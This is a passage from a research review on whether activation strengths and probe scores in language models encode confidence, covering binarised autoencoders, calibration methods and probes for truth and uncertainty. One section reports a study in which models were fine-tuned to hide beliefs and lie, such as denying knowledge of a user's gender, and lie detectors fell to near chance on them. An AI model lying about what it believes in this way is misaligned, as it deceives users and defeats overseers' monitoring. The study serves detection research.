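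Standard top-k autoencoders did poorly on the last two requirements. The researchers had linked general and specific features by how often they were active together, so cases where the general feature was completely inactive were already rare. Even so, the strengths of general and specific features were largely inconsistent with each other, and a stronger specific feature tended to go with a weaker general one. They call this pattern, which the India and Asia example shows, "soft" absorption. Autoencoders with a built-in hierarchy had the same problem. Matryoshka autoencoders, which nest smaller sets of features inside larger ones, reduced complete absorption but remained prone to the soft kind.

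This counts against reading the strengths of these features as confidence. It is not decisive, because the strengths of different features may convert into probabilities differently, which would make comparing two strengths directly unreliable. The test of whether the strengths of the general and specific features rise together used ranks, which makes it less sensitive to scale. But it compared the general feature with whichever specific feature was strongest, and that choice depends on the specific features' scales. The correlation could also be weak if the network were almost certain of the general concept in all the images.

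Some of the hierarchies were not strict implications either. One autoencoder grouped eggs under chickens, but as Grandien and colleagues point out, a network may well assign higher confidence to an egg being present than to the egg having come from a chicken. If activation measures confidence, "egg" should then activate more strongly than "chicken".

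## What is lost when activation strength is removed

Removing activation strength is a more direct way to find out what it does. Researchers record which features are on, or which entries of an activation vector are positive, then discard the sizes and measure how much worse the network or a classifier performs. If performance falls, the sizes carried information that the task needed, but that information could just as easily be about degree or salience as about confidence. If performance holds up, either the task didn't need the sizes or the test couldn't detect the information they carried.

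Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, removed activation strength from the layers of an image-recognition network. They set every positive response in a layer to 1 and the rest to 0, then fed the result to a linear classifier for 20 kinds of object. For the last layer before the output, mean average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks images, fell only from 74.1% to 73.7%. It fell more for the fifth layer (65.6% to 60.8%) and most for the first (25.1% to 17.7%). About 88% of the first layer's responses were positive, compared with 22% in the last, so setting them all to 1 left less information for telling images apart.

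*On Learning Expand-and-Sparsify Representations* (Asghari, Ram and Sinha, 2026) reports similarly small losses in layers that were binary during training. On 73 classification tasks, with at most 10% of a layer's units active, making the units binary lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point at every width.

### Binary sparse coders

Quirke and colleagues applied the idea to sparse autoencoders. They were concerned that the exact strengths of an autoencoder's features might contain hidden, uninterpretable information. One feature, for example, responded to documentation inside Python code over the top 70% of its activation range, but to many other kinds of text below that.

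Their binary coders choose features as a top-k autoencoder does, then set each active feature to 1. A given feature therefore adds the same vector to the reconstruction whenever it is active. Training works by following slopes, but the step from 0 to 1 is flat everywhere except at the jump, so the researchers used the slope of a sigmoid curve instead.

Most of the tests used skip-transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but predict the output of a network block from its input. A separate linear path computes the part of the prediction that doesn't need features. The researchers trained binary and continuous versions on SmolLM2-135M, a language model with 135 million parameters, using three random seeds for each.

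A second language model wrote an explanation of each feature from 40 examples spread across the feature's range of activation strengths. The model then used the explanation to predict which of 100 other passages activated the feature, as half of them did. The feature's F1 score drops with both false alarms and misses. In the main form of this test, when every feature counted equally, the binary versions matched or beat the continuous ones at every layer and every value of *k*.

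The model's next-token predictions got worse when the researchers replaced a block's output with a coder's, and worse still when the coder's features were binary. The strengths must therefore have carried information that the model uses. That information wasn't necessarily confidence, because losing the distinction between warm and scalding soup would also make predictions worse.

The gain in interpretability also disappeared when features were weighted by how often they were active. Some binary features were active on more than half of all tokens and had no clear meaning, while no continuous feature in the same layer was active on more than 10%. A few such binary features can dominate a weighted average. Suppose 99 features each score 0.9 and are active on 0.1% of tokens, and one feature scores 0.5 and is active on 50%. The plain average is about 0.90, but the weighted average is about 0.57.

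Quirke and colleagues suggest that the information in weak activations had moved into these very frequent features. If so, the weak activations weren't just noise, since storing noise elsewhere would serve no purpose. But they didn't trace this move, and the pattern may not be general. In a single run on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the binary version did better even on the weighted scores (0.80 against 0.66 on the main test).

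Another test, sparse probing, requires a classifier to recognise a concept from a few features. The researchers ran it before and after fine-tuning the coders to preserve the model's predictions.

| Layer | Continuous | Binary | Continuous, fine-tuned | Binary, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.4 | 64.5 | 69.1 | 64.0 |
| 9 | 60.3 | 66.9 | 60.4 | 67.8 |
| 18 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 66.4 | 68.9 |
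| 27 | 74.7 | 76.4 | 74.5 | 77.3 |

According to the paper's text, binary coders did worse before fine-tuning, but its figures show this only at layer 0. A binary variant that picks the strongest feature from each of *k* groups did at least as well as the continuous coder at all four layers. Recognising a concept in a text therefore doesn't seem to require knowing how strongly each feature was active.

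The classifier in this test still receives a graded value for each feature. According to *The Signs Were Always There*, which ran the same kind of test, the procedure averages each feature's activation over all the tokens in a document. A binary feature that is on for 3 of 60 tokens therefore has a value of 0.05, and one that is on for 30 has a value of 0.5. The value now reflects how often the feature was active.

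### Quantities spread over several binary features

A set of binary features can also represent a quantity on a single token. Suppose one feature turns on when a soup is above 20 °C, a second above 40 °C and a third above 60 °C, and each adds the same vector along the heat direction. The total then rises in steps with the temperature, even though each feature is only on or off. Three features could represent a probability in the same way, by turning on at 50%, 75% and 90%.

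In *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose that their autoencoder, which sets each feature to 0 or 1, splits continuous attributes, such as the components of a colour, into several binary features. Its training penalises features that are active too often or that vary together. At layer 11 of Llama 3.2-1B, it used 5,464 features, compared with 3,417 for a top-k autoencoder, but its features had a lower average interpretability score (0.36 against 0.44).

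At layer 14, the binary autoencoder had a reconstruction loss of 0.04, compared with 0.03 for top-k autoencoders and 0.00003 for a standard autoencoder with continuous features. The researchers see no significant loss of information from binarisation compared with other autoencoders, but these results support that only for the top-k design.

They also tested features with more than two levels. Two bits allow four values (0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1), and four bits allow 16.

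| Bits per feature | Possible values | Reconstruction loss | Features in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.0110 | 5,464 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.0077 | 4,195 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.0070 | 3,023 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.0066 | 2,841 |

Going from two values to four accounts for three quarters of the total improvement, so this autoencoder gets most of the benefit of recording strength from a coarse record. The number of features in use also falls by almost half, as expected if single graded features replace groups of binary ones.

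Cho and colleagues needed a measure of strength to interpret the purely binary features, so they calculated one from how unusual a feature's state is. A feature that is on for 1% of tokens gets log₂ 0.99 ≈ −0.01 when it is on and log₂ 0.01 ≈ −6.6 when it is off. A feature that is on for half of all tokens gets −1 in both states. Each feature has the same value on every token where it is on, so the measure reflects how rare the feature is and can't indicate greater confidence on one of those tokens than on another.

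### Binarised circuits

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) argue in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that it isn't enough to show that a feature is active exactly when a concept is present. A full explanation must also account for how strongly the feature activates, or claim that the strength doesn't matter. Interpreting strength as confidence is one attempt to account for it, and binarisation tests the claim that it doesn't matter.

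The researchers, who work at OpenAI, trained small transformers on Python code with most of their weights fixed at zero, in the sparsest case about 999 in every 1,000. They then looked for the circuit behind each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. They did this by deleting as many of the network's parts as they could while keeping the loss on the task at a set level. ("Deleting" a part here means freezing it at its average value.)

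To binarise a circuit, they allowed each remaining part only two values, a low one for activations below the midpoint and a high one for the rest. They chose starting values that did the least damage, then gradually sharpened the step between them during further training. Many circuits still worked afterwards. The results were noisy, but binarisation tended to do less damage in models with more total parameters and in models with more nonzero weights. The second trend is a problem for the method because adding nonzero weights also made circuits larger and harder to interpret.

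Some parts of the model were hard to reduce to on or off, even though the researchers understood them. One had three meaningful levels, for text outside any list, inside a list, and inside a list within a list. The activations of others grew steadily through the text so that the model would pay more attention to recent tokens. In both cases the strength represents a quantity other than a probability.

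In the circuit for counting brackets, for example, one part detects opening brackets, and an attention head averages the detector's output over all the tokens so far. This average measures how deeply the list is nested. A second head compares it with a threshold, which determines whether the model closes one bracket or two.

If each opening bracket counts as 1, a single bracket in 10 tokens gives a strength of 0.1, and two brackets in 10 tokens give 0.2. But two brackets in 40 tokens give only 0.05, less than the single bracket in 10 tokens. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did, closing one bracket where it should have closed two. Such lists also caused this error in ordinary dense models of similar ability.

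The circuit measures how deeply the list is nested, and this measurement shrinks as the text gets longer. The circuit contains no estimate of how sure the model is that the list is nested, so the falling strength doesn't show that the model is becoming less sure. The shrinking does change the model's prediction, so strength here affects the model's confidence in its output without representing its confidence that the list is nested.

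### Keeping only the signs

*The Signs Were Always There* removes sizes differently. It replaces each positive entry in the final activation vector with 1 and each negative entry with −1, then computes the next-token scores as usual. The table shows how often a model's original first choice stayed in first place or among the top five, over 200 prompts per model, using the signs of all entries or only the 800 largest.

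| Model | First place, all signs | Top five, all signs | First place, 800 largest | Top five, 800 largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 52% | 80% | 64% | 89% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 42% | 67% | 48.5% | 79% |
| Mistral 7B | 65% | 93.5% | 75.5% | 93% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36.5% | 55.5% | 50.5% | 75.5% |

The paper reports the top-five figures as 56–94% of next-token accuracy preserved. That is striking, because shuffling the signs among the entries reduced the figure to zero, but the loss is still substantial. In the largest model, discarding the sizes changed the first choice on nearly two prompts out of three. The better results for the 800 largest entries don't show that sizes are unnecessary, because the researchers used the sizes to select those entries.

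These results appear under the heading "Sign encodes content, magnitude encodes confidence". The experiment supports the claim about sign fairly well, but doesn't test the claim about magnitude. It shows that large entries contribute more useful votes than small ones. To show that magnitude encodes confidence, the researchers would have had to compare the magnitudes with some measure of how certain the model was or should have been.

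The appendices don't fill this gap, and some of their results favour reading activation strength as the degree to which a feature is present rather than as confidence. In toy networks that stored 16 or 17 features in five dimensions, or 41 to 46 features in 20 dimensions, signs alone identified 88–100% of the features. But inputs rebuilt from signs alone retained only 44–70% of the variance that the full activations explained. The paper concludes that signs show which features are active and that magnitudes refine "how much of each".

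In one experiment that measured output probability, researchers corrupted the subject of a factual prompt, which made the right answer less likely. They then restored the original signs at a single early layer but left the corrupted sizes in place. Across eight models, this recovered a median of 94–100% of the lost probability. At least at those layers, the models could regain nearly all of their output confidence without the original sizes. But later layers could still compute new sizes, so the result doesn't show that sizes are unimportant throughout the network.

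The paper also describes as calibrated a confidence measure that uses no magnitudes. For each candidate answer, it counts the entries of a late-layer activation vector whose signs match the answer's typical pattern. Confidence is the gap between the counts for the best candidate and the runner-up. This gap was usually larger when the best candidate was correct (AUC 0.73–0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation). Keeping only the half of the prompts with the largest gaps raised accuracy from 67–80% to 85–100%.

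In both tests, a larger gap goes with a better chance of being right, but neither test establishes that chance for a given gap, which calibration requires. The gap also predicts errors in the sign-matching method rather than in the model, which answered 95–100% of these prompts correctly.

Keeping only the sign of each entry in an activation vector preserves much of a concept's activation strength, because that strength combines many entries. For example, suppose a concept's direction is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The activation vector (3, 1, 2, 0.4) has a strength of 3.2 along it, and (3, 1, −2, 0.4) has a strength of 1.2. With signs only, the strengths are 2 and 1, which are coarser, but the first is still larger. In a vector with 4,096 entries, the strength along a direction with equal entries could still take 4,097 different values.

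### Why accuracy can survive when calibration does not

Most of these experiments measure whether the right label or token still ranks first. A classifier can rank the right label first even when its probabilities are badly wrong. Suppose a heat feature has a strength of 0, 1 or 2, with 100 texts at each level, and a readout converts strength *z* into log-odds of −2.2 + 2.6*z*. This gives probabilities of about 10%, 60% and 95%, which match the share of texts at each level where heat is present. If every active feature is then set to 1, the readout still predicts heat for the texts that had a strength of 2, but with a probability of 60% instead of 95%.

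| Original strength | Texts with heat | Probability from full strength | Binary, same readout | Binary, refitted readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 of 100 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 60 of 100 | 60% | 60% | 77.5% |
| 2 | 95 of 100 | 95% | 60% | 77.5% |
| **Accuracy** | | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| **Average loss** | | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.46 |

Accuracy doesn't change, because the readout predicts heat whenever the feature is active, at any strength. But the original readout now gives a probability of 60% to texts that contain heat 77.5% of the time, so its probabilities are no longer calibrated. Setting active features to 2 instead would make the probability for the same texts too high, at 95%.

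Refitting the readout restores calibration, since 77.5% is the correct frequency for active features as a group, but the readout still can't distinguish the 60% cases from the 95% cases. A monitor meant to alert a person only above 90% would work with the full strengths but never raise an alarm with binary activations. Accuracy stays the same in this example only because weak activations are right more often than not. The Arabic feature's faintest activations were right only a quarter of the time, so treating weak and strong activations alike for a feature like that would produce more false detections.

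The bottom row of the table gives the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability assigned to the correct answer. Unlike accuracy, it rises in both binary versions. Quirke and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both report losses of this kind, so their experiments are sensitive to damaged probabilities. But the loss also rises when the model prefers the wrong token, and neither group separates the two causes.

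None of the six studies reports comparing predicted probabilities with observed frequencies before and after removing activation strength. Gao and colleagues come closest. They remark that their circuits were often "quite uncalibrated" after pruning, which they corrected by rescaling and shifting the final scores. This miscalibration came from deleting parts of the network, not from binarising the parts that remained.

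To test whether strength represents confidence, an experimenter could binarise a heat feature in a running model, leave everything else unchanged, and compare the model's answers about sentences that differ in degree with its answers about sentences that differ in certainty. If strength represents degree, the model should become worse at distinguishing "the soup is slightly warm" from "the soup is scalding", but the probability it assigns to scalding soup after "the soup may be scalding" should stay the same. If strength represents confidence that the soup is scalding, the model should treat "may be scalding" like "is scalding" and give probabilities that are too high for uncertain cases. The experimenter would also need to binarise any other features that represent heat, because they could supply the missing information.

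## Probe scores compared with probabilities and stated confidence

People read a linear probe's score as a probability more often than any other measure of activation strength, because the sigmoid function turns it into a number between 0 and 1. Researchers who train probes sometimes compare these numbers with observed frequencies, which the binarisation studies did not do. They also compare them with the probabilities models assign to their answers and the confidence models state in words.

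### How training sets the scale of a score

Logistic regression adjusts a probe's weights and offset to minimise the cross-entropy loss. When the two classes overlap, some examples lie on the wrong side of the boundary. Larger weights increase the loss on those examples and reduce it on the others, and the best weights balance these two effects. The scale of the scores therefore depends on how often the probe is wrong.

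If a flat boundary separates the training examples perfectly, making the weights larger always lowers the loss. With endless training, the weights would grow without limit and every probability would approach 0 or 1. Researchers usually prevent this by penalizing the squared size of the weights, and the penalty then determines their scale. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses such a penalty for a probe that detects grammatical sentences.

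Take a probe with a single weight *w* and no offset. Its training texts about heat all have an activation of 1, and the other texts all have an activation of −1. Training minimises

log(1 + e⁻ʷ) + α*w*²

where α sets the size of the penalty.

| Penalty α | Best weight *w* | Probability of heat for a text at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 76% |
| 0.01 | 2.8 | 94% |
| 0.001 | 4.7 | 99.1% |
| 0.0001 | 6.6 | 99.9% |

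The texts, the direction and the accuracy are the same in every row. The probability changes only because the researcher chose a different penalty, so it can't be a measure of the model's certainty.

Perfect separation is common because activation vectors have many entries. Unless the points happen to be aligned, a flat boundary in *n* dimensions can separate any *n* + 1 points, whatever their labels. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes on 800 medical statements, and their smallest model has activation vectors with 2,304 entries. A flat boundary could have separated those statements perfectly even if the labels had been random.

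### Recalibration on held-out data

Researchers can correct the scale using labelled examples held out from the probe's training. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same number *T*, chosen to minimise the loss on the held-out examples. This leaves the ranking of the predictions unchanged, so it can't reduce accuracy, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out. Platt scaling learns both a slope *a* and an offset *b*, so a score *s* becomes the probability σ(*as* + *b*).

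Suppose a heat probe gives only four scores, and two held-out collections each contain 100 texts at every score.

| Score | Raw probability | Texts with heat, collection A | σ(score / 3) | Texts with heat, collection B | σ(score / 3 − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.2% | 12 | 12% | 5 | 5% |
| −3 | 5% | 27 | 27% | 12 | 12% |
| 3 | 95% | 73 | 73% | 50 | 50% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 88 | 88% | 73 | 73% |

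In collection A, the probe classifies 80.5% of the texts correctly, but its raw probabilities are far too extreme. Their average loss is 0.79, worse than the 0.69 from answering "50%" every time. Temperature scaling, which here divides the scores by 3, lowers the loss to 0.48 without changing any classifications. In collection B, temperature scaling can't fix the probabilities, because it always turns a positive score into a probability above 50%, and only half of the texts with a score of 3 contain heat. Platt scaling can also shift the scores, and it fits this collection with a slope of 1/3 and an offset of −1.

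Isotonic regression is more flexible. According to *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), it assumes only that the true probability never falls as the score rises. This assumption would still be wrong for a concept whose strongest activations are evidence that the concept is absent, which can happen when the two bell curves have unequal widths.

All three methods match scores to the frequency of the labels, so their success is only weak evidence about the model's beliefs.

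### Probe scores and the frequency of truth

Mishra and colleagues measured how miscalibrated raw probe scores were. They took 500 questions from a medical exam, paired each with its correct answer and a wrong one, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite the pairs in four styles, from textbook prose to internet slang. They then asked four language models whether each answer was correct and trained probes on the activations just before the reply.

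They used expected calibration error (ECE), which groups predictions into bins by probability, finds the gap in each bin between the average probability and the share of statements that are true, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. An ECE below 0.05 generally counts as well calibrated. The raw scores had a mean ECE of 0.341, about what a probe would get if it were always almost certain but right only two times out of three.

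Platt scaling reduced the ECE to 0.135 and isotonic regression reduced it to 0.234. Each method was fitted on only about 100 statements, which may explain why isotonic regression, the more flexible method, did worse. The test sets were equally small, which may have inflated the ECE for Platt scaling. With 100 statements spread evenly over ten bins, even perfectly calibrated probabilities would have an ECE of about 0.1 by chance.

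In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained truth probes on simple factual statements and tested them on quiz questions. The best calibrated probe was a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the widest gap between two classes. Its raw scores aren't probabilities, so the researchers had converted them using Platt scaling. On some tests, adding example questions to the prompt made other probes more accurate but worse calibrated. The researchers suspect those probes were overconfident.

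Probes can also be trained for calibration. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, studied models that compare two responses and pick the better one. They trained probes to predict whether the model's verdict was right by minimising the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). The table compares the probes' ECE with that of the confidence the models stated in words. They trained the probes on data from the first two collections only.

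| Test data | Llama 8B, probe | Llama 8B, stated | Llama 70B, probe | Llama 70B, stated | Qwen 32B, probe | Qwen 32B, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | 0.075 | 0.174 | 0.025 | 0.131 | 0.028 | 0.108 |
| PPE Preference | 0.093 | 0.166 | 0.047 | 0.121 | 0.077 | 0.194 |
| JudgeBench | 0.119 | 0.188 | 0.077 | 0.145 | 0.059 | 0.107 |
| RewardBench | 0.145 | 0.038 | 0.067 | 0.045 | 0.106 | 0.027 |

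The probes did better everywhere except on RewardBench, where the models' verdicts are more often right. Radharapu and colleagues call the probes conservative there. A probe that learned how often verdicts are wrong on harder comparisons would give probabilities that are too low on easy ones, where a model that always sounds confident would seem well calibrated.

These probes work well for deciding which verdicts to trust, but they aren't an independent check on stated confidence. The researchers had the models express their uncertainty in words before giving a verdict, so that the probe could pick up those words too. The probes also predict whether an output is correct, which is closer to output confidence than to concept confidence.

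### New wording, new collections and trained lies

Scores can also become worse at separating correct answers from wrong ones when the texts change. Mishra and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the chance that a random correct answer gets a higher score than a random wrong one. It fell by about 0.03 for medical specialties that were missing from the training data and by about 0.10 for new writing styles. It fell by 0.12 and 0.21 for questions from two other exam collections. Temperature and Platt scaling can't repair losses like these, because they keep the scores in the same order and AUROC depends only on the order.

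Changes in wording can lower performance even more. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports a direction for honesty with an AUROC of at least 0.9997 on questions in their original wording. On paraphrased questions, the AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, little better than chance. Swapping individual words lowered it about as much as translating a question into another language and back.

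Probes can also fail on negated statements. Bao and colleagues trained probes on statements without negation and tested them on negated versions. The probes beat chance on all six topics for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, but on none for Llama 2 7B. The researchers conclude that only more capable models have a consistent direction for truth. In the weaker model, a high "truth" score on a negated sentence would be no evidence that the sentence is true.

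A probe might fail because it learned the wrong direction, or because the model distinguishes truth from falsehood less well in unfamiliar text. To separate these cases, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered statements by adding typos, negating them, translating them, or rearranging them into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, then trained new probes on the altered text. Even the new probes separated true from false less well when the model assigned the wording lower probability. The model's answers to "true or false?" also became less accurate, and in one model their accuracy fell faster than that of the probes.

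This result is compatible with the scores measuring confidence. If a model is less sure about a fact in garbled English, scores for true and false statements should move closer together. The decline also appeared on questions the model answered correctly in their original form, but those correct answers don't show that the model was equally sure of the altered versions.

Deception probes are harder to test because the right label depends on what the model believes. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) fine-tuned 13 models to hide something and checked each model's written reasoning to confirm that it held the hidden belief. One model, for example, reasoned that the user was female and chose feminine forms in a French translation, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked.

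Three detectors that use activations or output probabilities had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81–0.85 (0.5 is chance) on models prompted to lie. On models trained to lie, this fell to 0.50–0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning reached 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept only models whose reasoning revealed what they believed. The researchers conclude that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what models believe.

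Cooney and colleagues also found an error in the code that set the alarm threshold for an earlier deception probe. The original study had reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false-alarm rate of 1%. With the error corrected, it caught 73.2%. The scores hadn't changed, so people can misread a particular score even when the probe ranks texts well.

### Whether probe scores obey the rules of probability

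If probe scores measure degrees of belief, they should pass the kind of consistency test that Grandien and colleagues applied to autoencoder features. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) ran such a test on 12 models. Their calibrated probes divided each statement's probability among "true", "false" and "neither". The "neither" category covers sentences about invented places and drugs. Other probes did the same for conditional statements of the form "Given *x*, *P*".

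In the three-valued logic that the researchers used, "Given *x*, *P*" is true only if *P* is true, so it can't be more likely to be true than *P* is. The logic imposes four rules of this kind. For every model and topic, at most 0.21% of pairs satisfied all four rules exactly, but the violations were mostly small. The typical adjustment needed to make the probabilities consistent was 1.5 percentage points for the locations of cities, 5.2 for the uses of drugs and 6.2 for the meanings of words.

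This near-consistency is weaker evidence for beliefs than it seems, because the researchers labelled the conditional statements according to the same logic. Two probes that predict those labels accurately will nearly satisfy the rules, whatever the model represents. Probes built from a simple difference of means deviated more from the rules. Dies and colleagues describe the probabilities as estimates of support, not direct observations of the model's degrees of belief.

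Small violations don't count strongly against the belief reading either, because an accurate reading of inconsistent beliefs would also be inconsistent, and the probabilities that models output can have larger violations. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to one, but *Beyond Calibration* (2026) measured a deviation of 0.293 for Qwen3.8-27B when it took the probabilities from the first token of the answer, and 0.122 when the model stated them.

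Dies and colleagues found another limit to what a single probability can represent. They called a belief stable if its probability stayed high under most of the conditions *x* that the model did not reject. They paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability, and had a simulated user challenge the model's answer three times. In 30 of 36 combinations of model and topic, the model's support for the less stable beliefs changed more on average, although most of the individual differences were too uncertain to rule out zero. The pattern still resembles the coin experiment, where a prediction based on more tosses should change less in response to new evidence.

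### Sentence probability and neighbouring concepts

A probe score might only reflect the probability the model assigns to the text. Grammaticality is a good test case because an ungrammatical sentence can be more probable than a grammatical one. "The key to the cabinets are on the table" contains a common mistake, and many correct sentences are so unusual that a model assigns them a tiny probability.

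Wang, Qiu and colleagues collected 50,000 sentences and made ungrammatical versions by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They then trained probes to tell the two apart. The probes also worked on collections of sentences that linguists had judged, and identified grammatical sentences better than the model's probabilities did. The rank correlation between probe score and sentence probability was only 0.09 to 0.47, depending on the model and the collection. On pairs where both sentences were grammatical but one described an implausible event, probability did better than the probe.

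The grammaticality score therefore differs from output probability. The directions for correct answers that Yu and colleagues studied, by contrast, mostly followed the probability of each answer. Medical correctness seems closer to that case, since Mishra and colleagues' probe distinguished correct from wrong answers only about as well as the model's probability of answering "yes" when asked whether an answer was correct. But the grammar study doesn't show that a higher score means the model is more certain that a sentence is grammatical. The score could instead reflect how grammatical the sentence is, since a sentence with five misplaced words is further from being grammatical than a sentence with one.

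A score can also mix two concepts that the model confuses. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* used arguments such as "All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. Therefore, some dogs are cats." The conclusion is false, but it follows from the premises. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-32B judged validity correctly without writing out its reasoning.

| Argument | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
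|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100% | 61% |
| Invalid | 68% | 98% |

The model was more accurate when plausibility agreed with the logic than when it didn't, by about 35 percentage points on average. In the activations of this model and Qwen3-14B, the directions for validity and plausibility had a cosine similarity of 0.48 to 0.64. The validity direction was much less similar to the directions for harmlessness and for whether one word names a broader category than another.

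Because the plausibility and validity directions are so similar, plausibility raises the probe's score for validity. The raised score may accurately reflect a mistaken belief in the model, rather than interference that should be removed, because the model's judgements shift in the same way and adding the plausibility direction to its activations changed its verdicts on validity. Recalibrating the probe against the true labels would hide this, because its probabilities would then match how often arguments are valid instead of how valid the model judges them to be.

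Across models and prompts, the bias tended to be stronger when the two directions were more similar. This similarity can't fully explain the bias, because written reasoning reduced the bias in Qwen2.5-32B from 35 points to 10 but, across models, did not significantly change how similar the directions were.

### How models compute stated confidence

Stated confidence is a good standard for judging a probe only if it reflects an estimate the model has made. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* examined this in Google's Gemma 3 27B. The prompt contained a trivia question and the model's answer, followed by a request to rate its confidence. The model could have worked out a rating when it reached the request, or it could have stored one earlier.

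The evidence favours the view that the model stores its confidence before it is asked for a rating. The line break just after the answer comes before the request, so the activation there can't depend on the request. When the researchers copied this activation from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, the model's rating fell, even though the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. Copying in the other direction raised the rating.

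The researchers also used a short prompt to trace how information reaches the rating. Around layers 22–28, information moves from the answer to the line break, and around layers 30–36, information moves from the line break to the position where the model writes its rating. Blocking this second step changed the first token of the rating in up to 21% of cases. Blocking the rating position's access to the question and answer changed that token in about 10% of cases, the same as blocking its access to an irrelevant position.

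The stored signal differs from the confidence reflected in the answer's token probabilities. Six measures based on the log-probabilities of those tokens together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activation at the line break explained 38%. The study interprets this as a separate evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. That evaluation may not be better, since the answer's average log-probability predicted correctness slightly better than stated confidence did (AUROC of 0.75 against 0.71).

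The researchers could also decode confidence from the activations at positions where steering had no effect on the rating, including the position immediately after the line break. A probe can therefore detect a signal that correlates with the model's confidence at a position where changing that signal does not affect the confidence the model reports.

### Directions for uncertainty itself

The stored signal in Gemma represents confidence in an answer, regardless of topic. Other directions may represent doubt about what a text describes, such as the directions for ambiguity and missing information in *U-Space*.

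Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, looked for such directions with logic puzzles in which the right level of certainty is known. A pencil is in a red, white or blue box. If the puzzle rules out the red and white boxes, the pencil is certainly in the blue one, but if it rules out only the white box, the pencil might be in the blue one.

Qwen3-4B, the model in the study, usually recognised the certain cases but was often too sure in the uncertain ones. It expressed certainty in 14% of the uncertain cases when it completed a sentence about the pencil, 27% when it could answer "I don't know", and 80% when it rated its confidence from 1 to 5. Anyone who compared a probe only with the numerical ratings would therefore be judging it against the least reliable of the three measures.

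The researchers then searched the middle layers for features that were more active in either certain or uncertain cases and that pushed the model towards "is" or "might". Most of the activity came from features common to both kinds of case, and features specific to certainty contributed hardly any of the push towards it. Uncertainty, however, depended on a small group of dedicated features. Suppressing the top 20 uncertainty features cut correct expressions of doubt from 99% to zero, while suppressing the top 20 certainty features changed nothing. Strengthening the uncertainty features by a factor of 2.5 corrected 32 of the 34 cases where the model had wrongly said "is".

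In this model, then, certainty seems to be the default, and doubt is an extra signal. Tripling the features' strength turned 30 of 82 wrong answers into "I don't know", which suggests that the features affect more than hedging words such as "might", although the researchers selected them partly for their effect on those words. The same change corrected only one of 241 overconfident numerical ratings. The evidence comes from one small model that answered without written reasoning.

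In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando and colleagues found sparse autoencoder features in Google's Gemma 2 models that activate depending on whether the model can recall facts about a named film, city, song or athlete. Strengthening the feature for unfamiliar names made the chat model decline to answer, while strengthening the one for familiar names caused it to make up facts about unfamiliar names.

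Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) described a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features for being unable to answer are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. The default is the opposite in Qwen3-4B, where certainty needs no dedicated signal. The tasks also differ, since Claude 3.5 Haiku had to recall facts and Qwen3-4B had to work out what a puzzle leaves open.

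The strength of a "known name" feature may reflect how familiar the name is, but it doesn't measure the model's confidence in any particular claim. A model can recognise Michael Jordan's name without having learned what he ate on a given day. A familiar name can also suppress the model's tendency to decline to answer, which can lead it to make something up.

### Probe outputs as an agent's beliefs

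Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, went further and treated probe outputs as a complete set of beliefs. The model gpt-oss-20b had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small grid drawn in text. One probe gave a probability for each position, another for having the key and a third for the door being open. The researchers multiplied these probabilities, removed impossible combinations and rescaled the rest to add up to one.

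They also used the model's moves to estimate how much it valued each state. Together, the beliefs and values determine the best move. Suppose the probes give a 60% chance that the agent is in a cell where only moving left gains a point, and a 40% chance that it is in one where only moving right does. Moving left is worth 0.6 points on average and moving right 0.4, so an agent that moves right gets 0.2 points less on average than it could have. The researchers call this loss the belief–action gap.

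Written reasoning reduced the average gap from 0.467 to 0.268, while the entropy of the decoded beliefs rose from 1.49 to 2.09. The model's moves therefore became more consistent with its supposed beliefs as those beliefs became less certain. The reduction in the gap depends on the estimated values, which predicted only 29% of moves on held-out states before reasoning and 45% after it, compared with 25% for guessing among the four possible moves.

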